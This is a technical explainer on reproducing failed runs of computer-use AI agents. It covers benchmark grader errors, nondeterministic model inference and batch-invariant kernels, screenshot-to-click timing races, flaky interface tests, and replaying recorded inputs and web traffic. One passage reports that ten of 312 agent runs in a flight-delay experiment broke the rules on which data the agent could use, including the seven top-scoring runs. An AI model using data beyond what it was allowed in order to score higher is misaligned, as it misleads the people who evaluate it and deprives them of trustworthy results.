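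A stable verdict can also be wrong. If the grader for the expense claim looked for an item called "Hotel" but the form stored it as "Accommodation", it would reject a correct claim every time. To rule this out, the developer has to compare what the grader checks with the instruction, then look for the same facts in the recording. In the example, the saved database contains the taxi fare and no second item under any name, so the failure is real.

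Dong and colleagues rechecked the grades in their audit of 150 recorded failures. Two AI models from different companies read every trajectory, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the trajectories, including all 74 on which the models disagreed. They found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, 10.7% because the grader had rejected valid work and 4.7% because the task was broken. Another 3.3% were unclear.

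| Benchmark | Failures audited | Valid work rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

The errors follow from how each benchmark grades. WebArena, which uses private copies of websites, grades partly by matching text, and it rejected an agent's correct list of five book recommendations. AssistantBench's questions are about the open web, where agents ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that no longer worked. One OSWorld task was to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. WorkArena checks records in a business database, much like the grader for the expense claim, and the audit found no wrong verdicts there. But with only 24 runs,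 the 3/*n* rule allows an error rate of up to about 12%.

These rates are rough. The 95% interval for the overall figure runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and the reviewers often disagreed. On the 104 runs that both models and both groups of people reviewed, the share judged wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the reviewer. That set deliberately included the hardest cases, so the disagreement would be smaller on a random sample. Without screenshots, one model found 8 cases of rejected work instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

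Reading the trajectory can also reveal the agent's mistake quickly. In 36 of the 122 genuine failures, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". A short script could look for repeated actions with unchanged screenshots, but Dong and colleagues haven't tested how well this works. The script could also mistake a page that is still loading for one where the action had no effect.

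Wrong verdicts make up a larger share of recorded failures as agents improve. Suppose five of 100 tasks have graders that always reject good work. A weak agent that fails 40 of the other 95 tasks has 45 recorded failures, of which 11% are wrong. A strong agent that fails only five of the other 95 has ten recorded failures, and half are wrong. So when a strong agent fails the same task every time, the grader should be one of the first things to check. The six tasks on which GPT-6 Astra never received full credit are examples.

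Long tasks give graders more chances to be wrong. Epoch AI counts an OSWorld 2.0 task as complete only if every checkpoint passes. If a task had 27 checkpoints and each had an independent 1-in-200 chance of rejecting good work, about 13% of perfect runs would fail. A single grading error affects the partial score less, and the list of failed checkpoints shows the developer where to look.

The audit covered only failures, so it can't show how often graders accept bad work, which also happens. Epoch AI found an OSWorld task in which the user complains that spreadsheet cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The sheet starts at 260%, and the grader accepts any lower value, even an unreadable 10%. High scores also deserve some suspicion. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that ten of 312 runs had broken the rules about which data the agent could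 use, including the seven runs with the highest scores. A developer comparing a failed run with a successful one therefore has reason to check that the successful one really succeeded.

### Repairing the graders

The 2025 repair of OSWorld shows what usually goes wrong. XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the graders and edited instructions only when necessary, to keep new scores comparable with old ones. Many graders had accepted only one of several good answers. One task required double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the grader rejected some agents' work because of how they handled the empty line between the paragraphs. Another required joining two data files but didn't specify what to do with the second header row. The new graders accept any reasonable choice. Other graders now allow small differences in colour or formatting, or give partial credit for a document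 that is nearly right.

Some graders that read websites depended on the exact structure of a page and broke whenever the site changed its design, so XLANG Lab switched to checking the page's address where it could. It replaced some websites that blocked automated visitors with similar ones that didn't. It also fixed the setup scripts that ran too early, a problem that changing the grader would not have solved.

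Ten of the 57 OSWorld runs in the audit by Dong and colleagues had wrong verdicts, even though all 57 came from the repaired version. Epoch AI also reviewed the benchmark after the repair and judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one task, the instruction specifies rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the grader also requires a pickup time of noon.

El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) made similar repairs to WebArena in *WebArena Verified*. They reviewed all 812 tasks, corrected faulty graders and clarified ambiguous instructions. They replaced loose text matching with comparisons suited to the type of answer, so two ways of writing the same date or price count as equal. They also ask agents to return answers in a fixed format, which removes much of the guesswork from grading. For tasks that change something on a site, the new graders check the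 data stored on the server.

These changes make it harder to compare runs from different times. Epoch AI found that the 2025 release had altered most of OSWorld's instructions, which seems inconsistent with XLANG Lab's account, and that about 10% had changed again since. If a task failed last month and succeeds today, the reason may be a new instruction or a more lenient grader, with no change in the agent. The recording should therefore include the instruction's exact text and the grader's version, so that the team knows which old runs to regrade when a grader changes.

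## Making the model's outputs repeatable

Once the developer knows the expense failure is real, they can try to make the run repeat, starting with the model. A seed or a temperature of zero makes token sampling repeatable, but neither stops the server from rounding its sums differently from one request to the next.

### Sampling and seeds

To choose the next token, the model computes a score *z*ᵢ for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler, the code that makes the choice, turns the scores into probabilities:

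*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *T* is the temperature. Lowering it gives the highest-scoring tokens a larger share of the probability. The formula doesn't work at zero, so the sampler takes the token with the highest score. Above zero, the sampler draws random numbers, and reusing the same seed makes those repeatable.

The seed has to belong to the request. If all the requests on a server share one random generator, another user's request can use up the number that this one would have received. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running models, avoids this. For each token, a hash function computes a number *u*ᵢ between 0 and 1 from the seed, and the sampler picks the token with the largest value of

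*z*ᵢ / *T* − ln(−ln *u*ᵢ)

This gives each token exactly the probability *p*ᵢ, but the same scores and seed always give the same token.

A seed doesn't help if the scores change. Suppose "Save" leads "Click" by 14.20031 to 14.20030 after the sampler adds the random term. If rounding lowers the score for "Save" by 0.00002, the sampler picks "Click". The same can happen at temperature zero whenever the two best scores are nearly equal.

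### How a busy server changes a token

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Each sum is rounded to fit, so the total can depend on how the additions are grouped. In mathematical terms, floating-point addition is not associative. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains this using a format with three significant digits. In that format, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, so adding 1,230, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right gives 1,230. Adding them in pairs gives 1,230 and 8, and their sum, 1,238, rounds to 1,240.

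Other users can affect the order of addition. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, use a sum of four numbers to show how:

1. The server processes several requests together in a batch, because this makes better use of the graphics processor (GPU). The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the server.
2. The kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, divide the work according to the batch size. With one request in the batch, a kernel splits the four numbers into pairs so that two cores have something to do. With four requests, both cores are busy anyway, so each adds whole rows from left to right.
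3. The two orders round differently, which changes the last digits of the token scores.
4. If two tokens are almost tied, a different one wins.
5. The model reads its own output as it writes, so every later token can change too.

A server would send back the same replies if it received exactly the same requests from everyone, but each user controls only their own, so one user's identical requests can get different replies. Many people attribute the differences to GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is not the cause. Its test multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time, and the computation that produces a model's tokens normally contains no step that depends on which core finishes first.

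To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different completions, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of the runs continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". The most common completion appeared only 78 times, so two completions picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. With kernels that always add in the same order, all 1,000 completions were identical.

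In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on a small Llama model, then again in changing batches, and compared the outputs. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. The next matching stretch was close to zero tokens long for most requests.

Atil and colleagues had noticed the problem in hosted models earlier, in a study first released in 2024, when they repeatedly ran models at supposedly deterministic settings. As Zhao and colleagues summarise it, the output varied in every hosted model tested, and the gap between the best and worst task outcomes available across the runs reached 70%. Two ordinary runs would differ by much less, because that gap is between the extremes.

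A run that generates 150,000 tokens has many chances to reach a near-tie between tokens, even though an agent's short replies and clicks leave less room for variation than a biography. In the expense claim, a single changed word in step 2 would enter the conversation history and become part of the input to every later step.

### Kernels that ignore the batch size

A kernel is batch-invariant if it computes the same result for a request whatever the batch size. Operations that process each number separately already have this property, but Thinking Machines Lab had to change the three that add numbers together.

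Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent each token, which requires summing their squares. An ordinary kernel gives each token's row of numbers to one core, but when there are few rows it splits each row across several cores to keep the other cores busy. The batch-invariant version never splits a row, so some cores sit idle in small batches.

Matrix multiplication consists of many sums of products. Ordinary libraries choose how to divide these sums based on the shape of the matrices, and sometimes split one sum across several cores. The batch-invariant version divides the work the same way for every shape. The lab's version was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library, while Gond and colleagues measured a 63% loss of speed on a multiplication from a Llama model.

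Attention, which lets each token draw on the ones before it, is harder to make repeatable. The sum runs over the whole preceding conversation, which for an agent includes many screenshots, so leaving it on one core would be slow. An ordinary kernel splits the sum into as many equal pieces as it needs to fill the GPU. With 1,000 earlier tokens, it might use four pieces of 250 at one moment and a different number later. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces, so it always splits those 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, with the boundaries in the same place. The server also has to lay out the stored data for earlier tokens in the same way whether it has just computed that data or kept it from a previous request.

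The lab measured the slowdown with a small Qwen3 model on one GPU, using vLLM, another open-source program for running models. Generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel.

SGLang's deterministic mode uses several of the lab's kernels and adds its own for attention. In 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced only one. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. It reports an average slowdown of 34.35% with the mode's two faster attention options, which is acceptable for a developer replaying one failed run.

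### Making determinism cheaper

The slowdown matters more when an evaluation shares a server with other work, because all the requests in a batch go through the same kernels, and one that requires determinism slows down the rest. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once in SGLang and got a total of 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic reply, the total fell to 415.

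The LLM-42 system generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and checks them before sending any to the user. Once it has a fixed number of new tokens, say 64, it runs them through the model again in a batch of constant shape, which gives the same arithmetic every time. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched one with the token from the check, and resumes from there. It also replaces the stored data from the fast pass, because small differences there could change later tokens.

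LLM-42 can check many tokens in parallel, which is much faster than generating them one by one. In the test with 11 requests, it reached 911 tokens per second. Even when every request needed a deterministic reply, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one workload, where it was 6% slower.

Zhao and colleagues, however, found that LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels when handling up to 256 simultaneous requests, all needing determinism. It discarded 18% of its fast tokens on a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters and 45% on another that sends each token through only some of its parts. Gond and colleagues had recomputed only 0.32% on the same conversation dataset, using a Llama model similar in size to the smaller Qwen. The two groups used different models and loads, so a team would have to measure the rate on its own model.

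Zhao and colleagues' CoRun keeps the batch size fixed instead of changing most of the kernels. It processes each prompt alone, then generates tokens in a batch that always has 256 places, filling the empty ones with padding. This produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels. But with only one active request, it was slower than those kernels when the batch had more than 64 places. It therefore suits a team running 149 reruns in parallel better than a developer stepping through one failure.

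### Checking that it works

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page says that a developer can switch on its batch-invariant mode with one environment variable, but the feature is still in beta. The list of tested models includes many text models but only two labelled as vision-language, both small Qwen3-VL models, which vLLM tested with single images and video. A computer-use agent often sends a long history of screenshots, so its requests fall outside those tests.

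Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tested several small models with the first version of vLLM's mode and found that none were batch-invariant on their machines. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, an engineer's account, describes a later vLLM test that failed intermittently on one type of GPU even with the mode switched on. The test compared the output of ordinary generation with that of a faster method that checks four tokens at a time, and the two should have matched.

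A team can check repeatability by sending a recorded request alone, then again while the server is busy. Comparing short replies is a weak test, since the Feynman completions matched for 102 tokens. Comparing the tokens' log probabilities is better because it reveals a rounding difference before it changes a token. Zhao and colleagues generated at most eight tokens for each of their 32 test prompts, but they also required the log probabilities to match exactly, which makes their result more convincing.

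The check applies to only one setup. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover changes to the hardware, software version, number format or the way the model is divided among GPUs, because any of these can change the arithmetic. The recording should include all four.

### What hosted providers offer

Most of the strongest agents run on hosted models, where the developer can't choose the kernels. In 2023, OpenAI introduced a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" that changed when the company updated its servers. OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promises only a "best effort" and says replies may occasionally differ even when the seed and fingerprint match. Microsoft's *reproducible output* page, which also covers both features, says such variation is "not uncommon".

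Newer models give developers less control. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature or return log probabilities, and it can call tools only through the Responses API. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* report that this API has no seed setting. Developers therefore seem unable to turn off sampling or fix the random numbers for a computer-use agent running on Astra.

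Anthropic used to let developers set the temperature to zero, while warning that the results would still not be fully deterministic. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any temperature other than the default. Software between the developer and the model can also discard a temperature setting without telling the developer. OpenRouter forwards requests to many companies' models, and its *sonnet 5* page says it silently ignores temperature settings for Claude Sonnet 5. Agno's *honor temperature 0 on claude for deterministic output* describes a bug in Agno, a toolkit for building agents, that treated a temperature of zero as if the developer had set nothing. The developer would have believed sampling was off while the model ran near a temperature of one.

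Some hosted models still accept a seed. Cohere's *predictable outputs* page says the same seed will produce the same tokens, but updates to the model may invalidate it.

Pinning a version means requesting one fixed release of a model instead of the latest. It prevents large changes but not all changes. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* page says that the weights behind a model ID never change, but that changes to the request router, safety classifiers and sampling code may slightly alter the model's behaviour. OpenAI's "chat-latest" name isn't pinned and moves to a new model every few weeks or months.

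On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images. The model names stayed the same, but OpenAI said results on visual tasks, including computer use, had improved and advised developers to rerun their evaluations. If the expense claim had failed on September 24 and a developer had rerun it two days later, the same model name and screenshot could have produced a different click because of the fix alone.

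Developers also need to pin the tool definitions. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* page, the model rejects an older version of the computer-use tool, so developers have to change any request recorded with that version before sending it to the model.

### Choosing a setup

For a failure on a hosted model, the practical choice is to replay the model's recorded replies to the harness. This reproduces every token, needs no new model calls, and works regardless of what the provider has changed since the original run. But it can't show what the model would have done with a different screenshot or instruction.

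To find that out, the developer has to switch from the recording to the live model partway through, and the recorded history may cause problems. Anthropic says the API for Claude Fable 5.1 checks that nothing before a saved block of the model's reasoning has changed, so painting over a card number in an earlier screenshot might make the saved reasoning unusable. With its GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI also changed how the API keeps reasoning when a developer edits the start of a conversation.

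A team that can run its own model can make live replies repeatable in two ways. The simpler is to use a single-stream server, which handles one request at a time. The batch size is always one, so the ordinary kernels usually add numbers in the same order each time. Gond and colleagues produced their reference outputs this way. Reusing cached data from earlier requests can change the order of the attention sum, so the developer should switch off the cache or empty it before each run.

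This is enough for one developer studying one run, but slow for dozens of runs in parallel. For those, it makes sense to use batch-invariant kernels or one of the lower-overhead systems. Either way, the team must be able to download the model's weights. If the failure happened on GPT-6 Astra, the team would learn little about the original cause by reproducing it on a local Qwen model.

The developer should also keep the temperature from the failed run and fix the seed, instead of setting the temperature to zero. At temperature zero, the model picks a different token wherever the original run drew a less likely one, so the replay may never reach the failure. Setting the temperature to zero can also change how often the agent succeeds.

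### When one pixel changes

Determinism guarantees the same output only for the same input. Suppose a text cursor is visible in one screenshot of the expense form and has blinked off in the next. Vision models commonly cut an image into small squares and turn each into a list of numbers. The cursor changes the numbers for one square, and attention carries the difference into the calculations for the tokens that follow. The effect is usually too small to matter. But if two tokens are nearly tied, it can reverse their order just as a rounding difference can, and the rest of the reply may then diverge. Batch-invariant kernels can't prevent this because the input itself has changed.

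Token agreement is therefore the right measure when the requests are identical byte for byte. On a deterministic server it should be 100%, and anything less points to a fault in the setup. When the screenshots differ slightly, token agreement can be misleading. In step 7, one reply might read "I'll save the hotel bill" and click at (912, 640), while another reads "Now save this item" and clicks at (905, 644). Few tokens match, but both clicks land on "Save item". A third reply might differ from the first by only one digit, clicking at (912, 690), and hit a different button.

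A tool can compare two clicks by looking up the on-screen element under each one and counting the clicks as equal if the element and the type of click are the same. Typed text usually needs an exact match, since one wrong digit changes the amount of a claim. For web pages, the browser can supply each element's position. For desktop programs, the tool may need the operating system's accessibility data, which describes the screen for aids such as screen readers, but some programs don't provide it.

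Matching the actions alone is not enough either, because a longer reply takes longer to generate and so delays the action. If the model had replied faster at step 7 and the same click had arrived 0.3 seconds after the screenshot, it would have saved the hotel bill before the dialog appeared at 0.4 seconds.

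## Controlling screen timing, clocks and input events

The result of step 7 depends on when the click reaches the page, so a developer reproducing the failure on a live page has to control the page's timing as well as the model's output.

### The gap between screenshot and click

Measured from the screenshot, step 7 goes like this:

| Time | Event | What is at (912, 640) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The harness takes the screenshot | "Save item" |
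| 400 ms | The dialog appears | "Discard" |
| 2,000 ms | The model's reply arrives | "Discard" |
| 2,100 ms | The click reaches the browser | "Discard" |
| 2,400 ms | The dialog has faded out and the panel has closed | An empty part of the page |

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give an exact condition for this kind of race. Let *s*₀ be the state of the page at the screenshot, *s*₁ its state when the action arrives, and Bind(*a*, *s*) the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The action goes wrong when

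*s*₀ ≠ *s*₁ and Bind(*a*, *s*₀) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*₁)

In step 7, the binding changes from "Save item" to "Discard". A dialog in the far corner of the screen would change the state but not the binding, so the click would still save the bill. The condition also covers a price that changes after the model has read it. Jiang and colleagues found a natural example on the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and can cover the spot an agent is about to click.

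The model's thinking time makes up most of the gap, here 2,000 of the 2,100 ms. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* reports that the gap ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds across ten OSWorld tasks, with a mean of 6.51 seconds. If a harness waits *w* seconds after each action before taking the next screenshot, and the gap after the screenshot is *g* seconds, a dialog that appears at a random moment falls in the gap with probability *g*/(*g* + *w*), ignoring the time the action itself takes. With OSWorld's standard wait of two seconds, that is 51% for the 2.1-second gap in the example and 76% for the measured mean. A slower model or a busier server makes the race more likely, even if the model's output is the same.

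*One Step, Four Clocks* tested a case much like the expense form. Two seconds after a page appeared, a banner pushed its "Continue" button down. The agent clicked where its screenshot showed the button and missed in all 100 trials. The right fix depends on whether the screen changes before or after the model's decision is final. The expense dialog appears 1,600 ms before the reply is complete, so a newer screenshot could still have changed the decision. If the dialog had appeared at 2,050 ms, after the reply was complete, only a faster click or a check just before the click would have helped.

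### Three policies for the model's thinking time

While the model works on its reply, a test environment can freeze, run for the delay in the recording, or run in real time.

Freezing prevents the expense failure. If the machine stops at 0 ms and resumes when the reply is ready, the click arrives 100 ms later by the machine's clock and saves the bill. The dialog appears 300 ms after that, the next screenshot shows it, and the agent dismisses it. Freezing still reproduces failures in which the model misreads a stable screen or chooses a bad plan, so it is a useful first test. If a failure persists in a frozen environment, it didn't require a change while the model was thinking.

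Freezing a page properly can be hard. Jiang and colleagues point out that browsers offer no standard way for an outside program to pause a page while the program chooses its next action. A developer who controls the test machine can suspend all of it, but the server may run elsewhere and keep the session timer running. After a long pause, the session could expire and cause a failure that the original run never had.

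Under the recorded-delay policy, the page runs for exactly 2,100 ms between the screenshot and the click. If the harness uses the stored reply, it delays the click until then. If it queries a live model that takes five seconds, the machine has to pause at 2,000 ms, when the original reply arrived, and resume once the new reply is ready.

The replay reproduces the late dialog only if the dialog opens at the same time as in the original run. The session timer that opens it started at login, so the developer has to reproduce the delays in steps 1 to 6 too. If each of those steps took 100 ms longer in the replay, the step 7 screenshot would come 600 ms later by the session timer. The dialog would already have been open for 200 ms, and the agent would see it.

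A recorded delay also stops making sense once a change to the prompt or model makes the reply much longer or shorter. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, use a possible substitute called a token clock. It advances the environment by

Δ*t* = *n*/κ

where *n* is the number of tokens the model generates and κ is a fixed rate, 64 tokens per second in their main tests. At that rate, the original two-second reply corresponds to 128 tokens. If a new version of the agent replied in 16 tokens, its click would arrive at 350 ms, just before the dialog. The run would succeed, but the race would still be there.

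In real time, any of these failures can happen, but the developer has to wait for one. The expense claim fails three times in ten, and that rate may shift with the load on the model's server. Combining real time with stored replies hides the failure, because the harness reads the stored reply almost instantly. The click arrives at about 100 ms and saves the bill, just as if the page had been frozen.

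The table assumes that the model gives the same replies as in the original run and that the harness doesn't deliver them early.

| Failure | Frozen | Recorded delay | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late dialog in the expense claim | Hidden | Reproduced | About 3 runs in 10 |
| Reply misses a deadline on the page | Hidden | Reproduced | Depends on server speed |
| Model misreads a stable screen | Reproduced | Reproduced | Reproduced |
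| Race that needs a different delay | Hidden | Hidden | Appears sometimes |

*One Step, Four Clocks* uses "Replay" differently, for a condition in which the agent receives changing screenshots but an action that was valid for the first one still counts as a success. This condition tests whether the changing screenshots themselves confuse the agent. Under its scoring rule, the bad click in the expense claim would count as correct.

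### Does controlled timing make a benchmark too easy?

Removing timing differences makes a benchmark easier to reproduce, but it may also make it easier to pass. Tang and colleagues tested this on 50 time-critical web tasks and games, such as bidding in a live auction. With the environment paused during thinking, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks at high reasoning effort. In real time, they completed 14% and 24%, respectively. With the token clock, which removes differences in server speed, they completed 30% and 34%.

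Pausing the environment can also change which settings look best. More reasoning helped all six models in the comparison when the environment was paused, but it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's real-time score from 16% to 8%. A team that chooses settings on a paused benchmark could end up with an agent too slow for real-time use.

The objection is therefore right about freezing, at least for tasks like these. The size of the drop doesn't apply to ordinary office work, because Tang and colleagues designed every task so that delay would matter. The *CUADebug* annotators also blamed the environment or tools for few of the OSWorld failures they studied. But OSWorld may contain fewer surprises than a real desktop. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) extends it with tasks whose screens change between the agent's observations, which existing benchmarks don't cover, according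 to the paper.

Making the timing constant also doesn't remove the race. A benchmark that always showed the expense dialog 400 ms after the step 7 screenshot would be harder than real use, since an agent with the same delay would fail every time instead of three times in ten. A benchmark can vary the timing and stay repeatable if the environment chooses when the dialog appears from a seed. The recorded delay is best for debugging, but estimates of how often an agent will succeed at work should come from an environment running in real time.

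### What makes interface tests flaky

Software teams had timing problems like these long before computer-use agents. In *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014) examined 201 code changes that probably fixed flaky tests in 51 Apache projects. They identified the cause in 161. In 74 of those, the test started something, such as a server, and didn't wait properly for the result. Another 32 involved threads interfering with each other, and 19 involved tests whose results depended on the order in which they ran.

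In *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests*, Romano, Song and colleagues (2021) studied only flaky tests that operate a graphical interface, collecting 235 from 62 web and Android projects.

| Cause | Web | Android | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting before the page or screen had finished drawing | 47 | 14 | 61 |
| Acting before network data had arrived | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Animation timing | 17 | 9 | 26 |
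| Differences in platform or layout | 25 | 19 | 44 |
| Problems with the testing tool | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Faulty logic in the test script | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| All | 152 | 83 | 235 |

The first three rows add up to 106 tests, or 45%, close to the 46% that Luo and colleagues found for poor waiting. Both groups searched for cases that developers had labelled as flaky or intermittent, so they missed timing problems that nobody had recognised.

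One of the interface tests resembles the expense claim. A script for the web tool JHipster waited until a button was displayed, but the shaded background of a dialog could still cover it. The click in the expense claim comes too late, whereas most of the timing failures involve acting too early. A test script acts within milliseconds, so it tends to act before the page is ready. A harness can make the same mistake by taking a screenshot too early.

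Luo and colleagues judged that adding one well-placed delay could trigger 63 of the 74 waiting failures. Delaying the expense click until 2,100 ms works on the same principle. They also found that 24% of the fixes changed the program being tested, and that 94% of those changes repaired a real bug in it. A timing failure may therefore be worth reporting to the application's maintainers. The designers of the expense form, for example, could disable "Discard" for the dialog's first second, which would protect people as well as agents.

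### Waiting, animation and the clock

The most reliable remedy for acting too early is to wait for a condition, such as a button becoming clickable, instead of a fixed time. Of the 74 waiting failures that Luo and colleagues studied, developers fixed 42 by waiting for a condition, and 23 of those fixes removed the flakiness completely. They fixed 20 with a fixed delay, which never removed it completely. In one example from Romano and colleagues, developers of the web framework Next.js raised a delay from three seconds to ten. The longer delay made every run slower, and the test could still fail on a slow enough machine.

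OSWorld's harness uses a fixed delay too. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the delay in their fast setup, GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" dialog and received a screenshot that didn't show it. The model requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later. Although the setup responded much faster, the average task time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds.

Ideally, the harness would have waited for the dialog, as a test script can when its author knows what should appear next. A general-purpose harness has no such information, but it can wait until two successive screenshots match, with a time limit in case they never do. A spinning progress indicator can make it wait for the full time limit, and a page that briefly stops changing before it loads more content can end the wait too soon.

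When a program names the element it wants to click, Playwright waits until the element is visible, has stopped moving, is enabled and would receive the click. In step 7, it would detect that the dialog was covering "Save item" and delay the click. However, Playwright's command for clicking at coordinates skips these checks, and computer-use agents usually reply with coordinates.

A harness can check for changes just before the click. The check in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* compares the area around the target, the whole screen and the list of open windows with their earlier state, which takes less than 0.1 seconds. It misses changes to the page's structure that don't alter any pixels. Jiang and colleagues instead monitor the page's structure and layout, and cancel the action if a relevant change has occurred.

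After cancelling a click, the harness can take a new screenshot and ask the model again. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, this worked in 98 or 99 of 100 trials when the screen changed once and then stayed still. Asking again failed every time when a balloon kept moving at four pixels per second, because the new reply was also out of date. The expense dialog stays on the screen, so asking again should work. To reproduce the original failure, the developer has to leave out the check, since it would block the click that caused the problem.

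Disabling animation removes another source of variation. Developers of the component library wix-style-react did this by setting the duration of every animation and transition to zero. Disabling animation can also remove evidence. If the expense dialog disappeared immediately instead of fading, a screenshot taken just after the click would no longer show the pointer over "Discard".

Fixing the clock helps with failures that depend on the date. Romano and colleagues describe a date picker test that failed on the first two days of each month. Developers could reproduce the failure by setting the date in the test. Playwright can give a page a fixed date, or pause the page's JavaScript timers and advance them by a chosen amount. For step 7, the developer would install Playwright's clock before the page loads, pause it at the screenshot, advance it by 2,100 ms and send the click. If a timer in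 the page triggers the session warning, the dialog appears 400 ms into that interval.

Playwright's clock doesn't control the company's server, animations written in CSS (the language for styling web pages) or other desktop programs. If the server sends the warning, the developer has to control the server's clock too. For desktop programs, one option is to run the whole machine on virtual time.

### Replaying clicks and keystrokes

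Input recorders save a user's actions so that a developer can repeat them. *WaRR* (Andrica and Candea, 2011) describes a recorder built into a web browser. For each click, it saves the element's place in the page structure, the coordinates and the time since the previous action. When the replay can't find the element in its old place, it tries a less exact description.

*RERAN* (Gomez, Neamtiu and colleagues, 2013) works at a lower level, recording the raw signals from an Android phone's touchscreen and sensors and replaying them with the original timing. This preserves gestures such as swipes and pinches, which a list of clicked elements would lose. RERAN doesn't record network replies or camera images. A successor, VALERA, also records these, along with the order in which the app handles events. Another successor, Mosaic, translates touches between devices with different screens.

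*Record and Replay for Android: Are We There Yet in Industrial Cases?* (Lam, Wu and colleagues, 2017) tested several record-and-replay tools on three popular apps. It compared how well the tools reproduced common tasks, how large the recordings were, and whether the recordings still worked at a different screen resolution, which is hard to achieve for any tool that stores raw coordinates.

Coordinates also break on a single device when the layout shifts. If the expense form gained a banner 60 pixels high, "Save item" would move from *y* = 640 to *y* = 700, and the recorded click would hit whatever was now at 640. Replay by element would still find the button, but it breaks when the page's structure or labels change. In *Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?*, Chevrot, Vernotte and colleagues (2025) describe a Playwright script that finds a search bar by its internal name, "sPattern". If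 developers rename the field, the script fails even though the page looks the same.

To reproduce the expense failure, the replay should send the recorded coordinates at the recorded time, on the same version of the page, and use the element only as a check. If the replayed click lands on "Discard", the race has happened again. Finding elements is usually better for maintaining a test over many versions of a website, but here it would hide the bug, because a replay that searched for "Save item" would either wait for the dialog to close or click the intended button.

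### Keeping the pixels the same

When a live model takes part in the replay, small visual differences can also change its reply. The developer can prevent most of them by fixing the display before recording and using the same settings in the replay:

| Source of difference | How to fix it |
|---|---|
| Fonts | Use one machine image with the same font files and text-smoothing settings |
| Scaling | Set the screen resolution, window size, browser zoom and display scale |
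| Text cursor | Turn off blinking or hide the cursor |
| Displayed time | Set the clock and the time zone |
| Animations and progress indicators | Disable them, or take the screenshot at a fixed point on a controlled clock |
| Browser and graphics hardware | Use the same browser version and draw the page in software |
| Image processing | Use the same format, compression and resizing code |

Romano and colleagues give examples of two of these. A bug in Internet Explorer slightly altered the border of a drop-down menu in screenshots, and different default window sizes cut off part of another menu. Image processing is easy to overlook because it happens after the page is drawn. Aggarwal and colleagues' fast setup sends screenshots as high-quality JPEGs, which discard some detail, so switching to that setup from one that uses lossless PNGs changes the pixels even when the screen is identical.

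Some screenshot comparison tools can mask a region, such as the clock in the corner. Masking affects only the comparison, so the model still receives the changing time unless the developer also fixes the clock. If the harness uses stored model replies, such differences can't change what the agent does, so a mask is enough.

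## Replaying websites from recorded traffic

Controlling the clock and the display doesn't help if the website has changed since the failure. If the company redesigns its expense form a month after the failed run, a developer who recorded the traffic between the browser and the old site can still serve the old form.

### How a recorded site answers

A browser builds a page from many separate requests, one for the HTML document and others for scripts, images and data. A developer can record each request and its response with a browser automation tool or a proxy, a program that sits between the browser and the network. During replay, the same program intercepts each request and returns the response stored under a matching key. The key usually combines the request's method (GET to fetch something, POST to send something), its address and any data sent. Cutting off the network during replay prevents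 requests from reaching the live site unnoticed.

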